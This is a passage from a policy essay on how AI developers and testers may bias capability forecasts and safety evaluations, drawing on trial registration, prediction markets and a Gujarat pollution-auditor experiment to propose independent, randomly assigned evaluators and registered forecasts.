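The kind of outcome measured also changed. By a rough count from their list, about half of the earlier trials measured something intermediate, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, compared with 4 of the later ones. But this doesn't explain much of the drop, because among trials that measured deaths or serious illness, the share finding a benefit still fell from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

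Registration plausibly helped restrain bias by stopping forecasters from choosing a test after seeing the results. This matters for AI because a developer tests a model in dozens of ways and can nearly always find a test afterward that agrees with its forecast. But registration doesn't stop Mara from making a convenient choice before she files, such as using a baseline that gives her a later date.

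### Forecasts with no date

Developers rarely make forecasts that anyone could score. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, recommended that companies forecast future abilities as well as test for current ones, and cited Anthropic as the example to follow. METR (2025) published a template framework for developers to adapt, which includes a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers of risk. Following the recommendation or the template produces a scorable forecast only if the developer gives a date and a probability.

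In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross this threshold "in the near future". Three months later it treated a model as having High capability. The forecast looks good, but it gave no date, so it would have looked almost as good if the decision had taken two years.

*AI and Biological Risk*, the blog post that quotes OpenAI's statement, gives more specific forecasts. Its median dates are late 2025 for AI that can help novices with known biological weapons, late 2026 for AI that can help experts develop new ones, and early 2028 for AI that can help novices develop new ones. The post lists signs to look for, such as reports from developers, but names nobody to judge them, and its author is unsure what "significant support" would mean.

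### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman gave September 2026 as the date for an AI assistant that could work like a research intern, and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that "according to our measurements" the company had reached the first goal. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and announced the result.

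OpenAI defines the intern as a human-directed system that can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help, so the evidence can be read either way. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which is much less than a few days.

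OpenAI also reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. As eWeek points out, this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI called its methods preliminary and warned that some of its figures are hard to interpret, caveats that an advertisement could have left out. Its claim may well be right, but nobody could have proved it wrong, and OpenAI had an interest in meeting its own target on time.

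The March 2028 goal is still open, so OpenAI could register it now. For instance, it could give an outside judge 50 past research projects and say in advance how many an automated researcher must complete, in how many days and with how many instructions from people. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose other measures that a company could set in advance, including how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to computing rather than staff. They warn that no single measure tracks automation perfectly, so OpenAI would have to name several and say how it would combine them.

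### Questions that Anthropic answers itself

Outsiders have written more careful questions about Anthropic's thresholds, but most depend on what Anthropic announces. The online forecasting service FutureSearch put a 78% chance on Anthropic formally stating before 21 May 2027 that a model has crossed one of its next tier of thresholds, or activating the matching safeguards by then. Anthropic declared in the November prospectus that its AI research threshold had been met, but FutureSearch concluded that this did not settle the question, because the declaration was about the company's progress and named no model.

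FutureSearch thought the question would most likely resolve yes through a risk report, due around February 2027, describing new safeguards. It also recognized that the question could resolve no if Anthropic called the same safeguards a policy update, published the report late or renamed its tiers. The 78% forecast would receive a Brier penalty of 0.05 if Anthropic installed the safeguards and said it had "activated" them, but 0.61 if it installed the same safeguards on the same models and described them in blander words.

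Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions, and readers treat the price as a probability. Two of its questions concerned whether a model would reach ASL-3 by the end of 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without claiming that the model had crossed the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written one of the questions, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, used his own judgement and settled it as yes. One trader objected that Anthropic's step was only precautionary.

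Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required an announcement "without hedging". Its author was also about to settle it as yes, but decided to wait for a final determination after a reader pointed out the same problem. Someone who had given 90% on both questions would have received a penalty of only 0.01 on the one that Mowshowitz settled, but would receive 0.81 on the other if the determination never came. The unsettled question traded at 89% on one copy of its Manifold page and at 37% when *AI and Biological Risk* quoted it. Traders were betting at least partly on how its author would read Anthropic's wording.

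A company can also change the threshold while the question is open. One Manifold question about ASL-4 quoted Anthropic describing the level as "not yet defined". Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) runs from July 2025 to 2041, but Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy in February 2026 and expects to change it again. Manifold's *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3* handled this better than most. Its author promised to void the question after six months if Anthropic adopted a policy of not disclosing the answer, and updated the criteria when Anthropic reorganised its thresholds.

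Few people forecast on these questions, so the probabilities deserve little weight. The Metaculus question had two forecasters. On Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4 [metaculus]*, the chance of a crossing was 50% before the first half of 2028 and 48% before the second half. These figures can't both be right, because anything that happens before the earlier date also happens before the later one.

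It is even worse for a company to judge its own result if it has also forecast that result. Suppose Mara's company published her 20% forecast of a crossing, and the trial result is ambiguous. The forecast's penalty is 0.04 if the company decides that no crossing occurred and 0.64 if it decides that one did, so the company has another reason to deny the crossing. *Long list of AI questions* suggests handing hard cases to a "resolution council", which would help only if the council were independent of the company.

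### Traders who know what is coming

People now bet real money on some of these questions. The Information reported that bets on one new OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. It also reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, implied an 11–15% chance that OpenAI would announce human-level AI in the following year. OpenAI's staff would know about such an announcement first.

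OpenAI fired an employee in early 2026 for trading on confidential information in prediction markets. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), citing WIRED, a financial-data firm identified 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events across 60 accounts. Thirteen new accounts had bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled a web browser. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove who placed the bets. OpenAI had banned such trading by then, but few of the more than 100 companies and other firms that Semafor contacted for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) had explicit rules.

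Insiders can reveal what they know through their bets even without a financial reward. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes how, in 2023, traders on Manifold who knew about a forthcoming public statement on the risk of extinction from AI revealed it this way.

An insider who only foresees an announcement makes the market more accurate, though at other traders' expense. Insider betting is more of a problem when the insider can influence the announcement. For example, the market gives an employee who has bet $20,000 on "no determination before 21 May" a new financial reason to argue for waiting until June.

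### Too few outcomes, and too few forecasts on record

A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster shaded her forecast. If she correctly believes that a model has a 30% chance of crossing a capability threshold but reports 20%, the model will not cross it seven times out of ten. Each time, her dishonest forecast will score better than the honest one would have (0.04 instead of 0.09, where lower is better). With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher would need about 137 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that her 20% forecasts come true 30% of the time, but developers have made only a handful of threshold determinations.

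Forecasters can be scored more often if they predict intermediate results. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave an 85% chance that a leading AI would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. Anyone can check that forecast against published scores, but a forecaster who is unbiased about software tests might still be biased about weapons, where the stakes are different.

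Some faults in forecasts can be detected before the outcomes are known. In late 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and had them give ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers. Carlini (2025) reports in *AI forecasting retrospective* that, on a question about a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow that no possible answer would fall inside more than half of them. This shows overconfidence in people with no obvious stake, but not whose forecasts were too early or too late.

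A forecaster who chooses which forecasts to register can also make her record look better than it is. A developer could register ten forecasts and later publicise the three that came true, or never register the one its staff find most worrying. The heart researchers had much less choice, because American law required them to register such trials and many major journals would not publish an unregistered one. The nearest equivalent would be for a developer to make a forecast for every threshold in its safety framework each time it publishes a risk report. Anthropic already publishes these reports every three to six months.

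Secrecy is a harder obstacle. Anthropic, for example, redacted its forecasts of future models from METR's report. A company can register a secret forecast by publishing its hash, a short code computed from the document that would change if anyone altered a word. The company would have to add some random text to the document first, or outsiders could find the forecast by computing the code for every percentage from 0 to 100. When the forecast is no longer sensitive, the company releases the document and anyone can check that it matches the hash. But a company could withhold the forecasts that turned out badly, so somebody outside it has to hold a copy. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some measures of AI research, and companies could submit forecasts the same way.

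Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose Mara reports a 60% chance of a crossing by December, and the company responds by postponing training until the new year. No model crosses the threshold, and she gets a penalty of 0.36 even though her warning worked. A forecaster who expects this will report less than she believes, even with no money at stake. She could instead register a conditional forecast of 60% if the company trains the model on schedule, with the question voided otherwise. Boutilier notes that such forecasts are harder to reward properly, because the outcome is visible only for the decision the company makes. The company could also avoid a bad score by starting the training a week late, so the record would need a rule for how much delay counts as a change of schedule.

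## Can independent testing and funding restrain bias?

If the developer picks and pays the judge who decides whether a registered forecast came true, that judge has a stake in the answer. The best evidence on how to remove that kind of stake comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half the factories to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

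The old rules contained safeguards. Auditors had to renew a state certificate every two years, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But a factory could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

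The researchers changed four things. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so a factory couldn't hire a friendly one or dismiss one who reported unfavorable results. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

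Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat measurements exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings wrongly showed a factory within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported higher pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining the new system.

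Average pollution from the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the factories in the year before the study, so owners had reason to fear an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues could not say which change mattered most, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. They did find non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped separately. They also argue that the changes depended on one another. Without repeat checks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency.

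Assigning AI testing contracts at random could reduce testers' incentive to write lenient reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lenient report raises a tester's chance of a $5 million follow-up contract from 50% to 90%. Leniency is then worth an expected $2 million. If repeat tests catch one lenient report in five, the penalty for being caught must exceed $10 million to make honesty the more profitable choice. If someone else assigns the next contract at random, leniency doesn't improve the tester's chance of getting it, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

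### Disclosing the conflict instead

Letting developers keep choosing their testers and telling the public about the relationship would be cheaper. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, showed how this can go wrong. Participants earned more for accurately guessing the value of a jar of coins. They had seen the jar only from a distance, but had help from advisers who had examined it closely.

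Advisers who were also paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not enough, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know. Advisers may have exaggerated more when the incentive was disclosed to offset the discount they expected, or because they felt free to do so once the guessers had fair warning.

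Later experiments found ways to make disclosure work better. Sunita Sah, with Loewenstein and Cain, found that people who were told about an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. Sah and Loewenstein also found that advisers who could avoid a conflict often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it.

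Disclosure may do less damage in AI testing because a government, unlike the guessers, can ask for a second opinion on a model. The main benefit of disclosure may come before testing starts, because a tester that has to publish its contract has a reason to turn down terms that would embarrass it.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic and could publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar pledge days later. These embedded evaluators are supposed to have roughly an employee's access. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. With such access, they could expose a one-sided search for evidence like Mara's.

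The companies still choose their evaluators. Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that, for an evaluator to be independent, AI companies should not own or govern it or do significant other business with it, and its pay should never depend on its findings. An evaluator could meet all these sensible conditions and still want the developer to hire it again.

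METR, which covers its own costs, has the best terms so far. In October, six of its employees received office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

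Evaluators had to negotiate for control over their own reports. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after their pledges. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

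Newer evaluators have weaker rights. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. A trial period is reasonable when two organisations have little experience working together, but it also gives the tester a reason to please the developer. There is no evidence that SecureBio has softened its work, but Anthropic could reduce the incentive to do so by letting an outside body decide when an evaluator has earned more freedom.

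### Would a law do better?

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can withdraw, but a law can prevent this. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's Assembly Bill 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors.

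Gujarat had mandatory annual audits and certified auditors before the experiment, yet more than a quarter of the readings were false. Audit laws and registers can keep out unqualified auditors and let officials punish those who break the rules, but they don't remove an auditor's incentive to be lenient if developers can choose anyone on the register.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would require large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator and publish a risk report every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A government agency could block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks. But because developers would do the hiring, they would still choose their own evaluators, as in Gujarat's old system.

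On 30 November, Amodei proposed stronger rules. Mathur reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and regulators could block a model's release, training or use inside the company. If an agency runs the tests, the developer can't choose its tester, but if licensed firms run them, the result will depend on whether the agency assigns the firm and who pays it.

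The power to block a model matters because honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat only where factories expected penalties. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a response to Amodei's plan, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) supports audited risk reports but doubts that they would restrain a company determined to game them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with Senate Bill 53 and kept its own scaling policy alongside it. Repeat testing would help because an inspector who retests the model doesn't have to rely on the company's report. It would also be easier than in Gujarat, where pollution changed from day to day, because a developer can save the exact version of a model that the first tester examined.

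Amodei has a stake in these rules too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that they would burden new companies and protect established ones such as Anthropic. The June proposal partly addresses this objection, because it covers only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt, though a fast-growing rival might soon be covered.

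### Too few testers and too many secrets

Random assignment needs several qualified testers. Duflo and colleagues could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year, but very few organisations can assess a frontier AI model. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity. That should help, but most of the new testers may then depend on money from developers.

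Until there are more testers, a regulator could assign individual specialists to each developer instead of whole organisations. If three qualified organisations had ten specialists each, the regulator could draw a mixed team of six for each developer from the pool of 30. No organisation would then depend on one developer's goodwill, and team members from rival organisations would probably notice a lenient judgement.

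Developers worry that evaluators who move between companies will take secrets with them. Anthropic gives this as its reason for withholding the design of its models, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but says it will generally try to share the design when an assessment really needs it. METR also keeps its embedded team's work hidden from colleagues, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

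Some other precautions under discussion could make evaluators less independent. Reuters reports that companies might bar an evaluator from working at two developers at once, which would shrink the pool of available evaluators and make each one more dependent on a single company. Companies might also have employees watch the evaluators work. That would conflict with METR's proposal for private interviews with staff, who may be less candid if a colleague is listening.

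Testers also share an interest in more testing. Under a fixed fee, no tester earns more from a single alarming report, but all testers gain if governments come to believe that AI needs more auditing. A repeat check by another testing firm wouldn't correct for this, because that firm has the same interest. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the measurements held a different class of certificate and could never have audited the factories in the study. Universities that agree not to sell AI audits could repeat the AI tests.

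The American Conservative objects that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the leniency such ties would be expected to produce. The magazine also says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion, but Anthropic's announcement gives that figure as the minimum each company expects to invest.

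Government testers don't depend on developers for business, but they answer to politicians. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests some developers' models, works for an administration whose president has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "hoax", the Los Angeles Times reports. Officials under such pressure could test fewer models or interpret a vague threshold leniently, while a government alarmed about AI could pressure them to do the opposite. Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that there are no universal standards for testing AI safety. Without them, it would be hard to prove that officials had let politics influence their testing.

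Amodei's plan would limit the damage from a weak federal tester. Federal law would set a minimum, states could pass stricter rules, and companies that complied could still be sued for harm, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A developer that had persuaded a federal agency to issue a lenient finding could therefore still have to defend its conduct in court.

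### Checking forecasts as well as models

Most of these arrangements check models that already exist. An evaluator can confirm that today's model falls short of a threshold without forecasting when a later one will cross it. The audits may also be too infrequent. In under three months, Anthropic went from reporting an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2" to declaring that its AI research threshold had been met, and an annual audit could have missed the whole change. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s.

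Amodei's proposed risk assessments before training would rely partly on forecasts. If a regulator can block a training run, a developer has much more reason to predict that the resulting model will be safe. The regulator would need a forecast from people who don't share the developer's interest in approval.

A regulator could adapt the Gujarat rules to AI forecasting. It would assign a forecasting team to each developer at random and pay the team a fixed fee from a levy on all large developers. The team would see the developer's test scores, training plans and computing budget, and would record its own forecast before seeing the company's. Suppose the company gives a 20% chance that its next model will cross a threshold and the team gives 45%. The regulator couldn't tell from the gap who is right, but it could require both sides to explain the difference and tell the company to prepare safeguards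 based on the 45% figure until they do.

Repeat checks are harder for forecasts, because nobody can return ten days later to measure a threshold crossing that may be two years away. A second team could instead make its own forecast from the same file. If both teams are impartial, their forecasts should differ only through honest disagreement. Regulators could also copy the comparison of audit firms that worked under both systems. They would check whether the same teams regularly forecast later dates for developers that hired them than for developers they were assigned to. If the developers' models were otherwise similar, such a pattern would be evidence of bias before anyone knew the outcomes.

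The regulator could pay teams for accuracy only once the outcome was known. It could hold back a third of each team's fee and pay it out according to a proper scoring rule, using intermediate results such as test scores to avoid waiting years. In Gujarat, the best-paid auditors earned 50% more per audit than the worst-paid, so the bonus was large enough to notice.

Embedded evaluators could start now with a simpler job, holding copies of a company's secret forecasts. They already work under binding confidentiality agreements, and they could later check whether the company had published every forecast.
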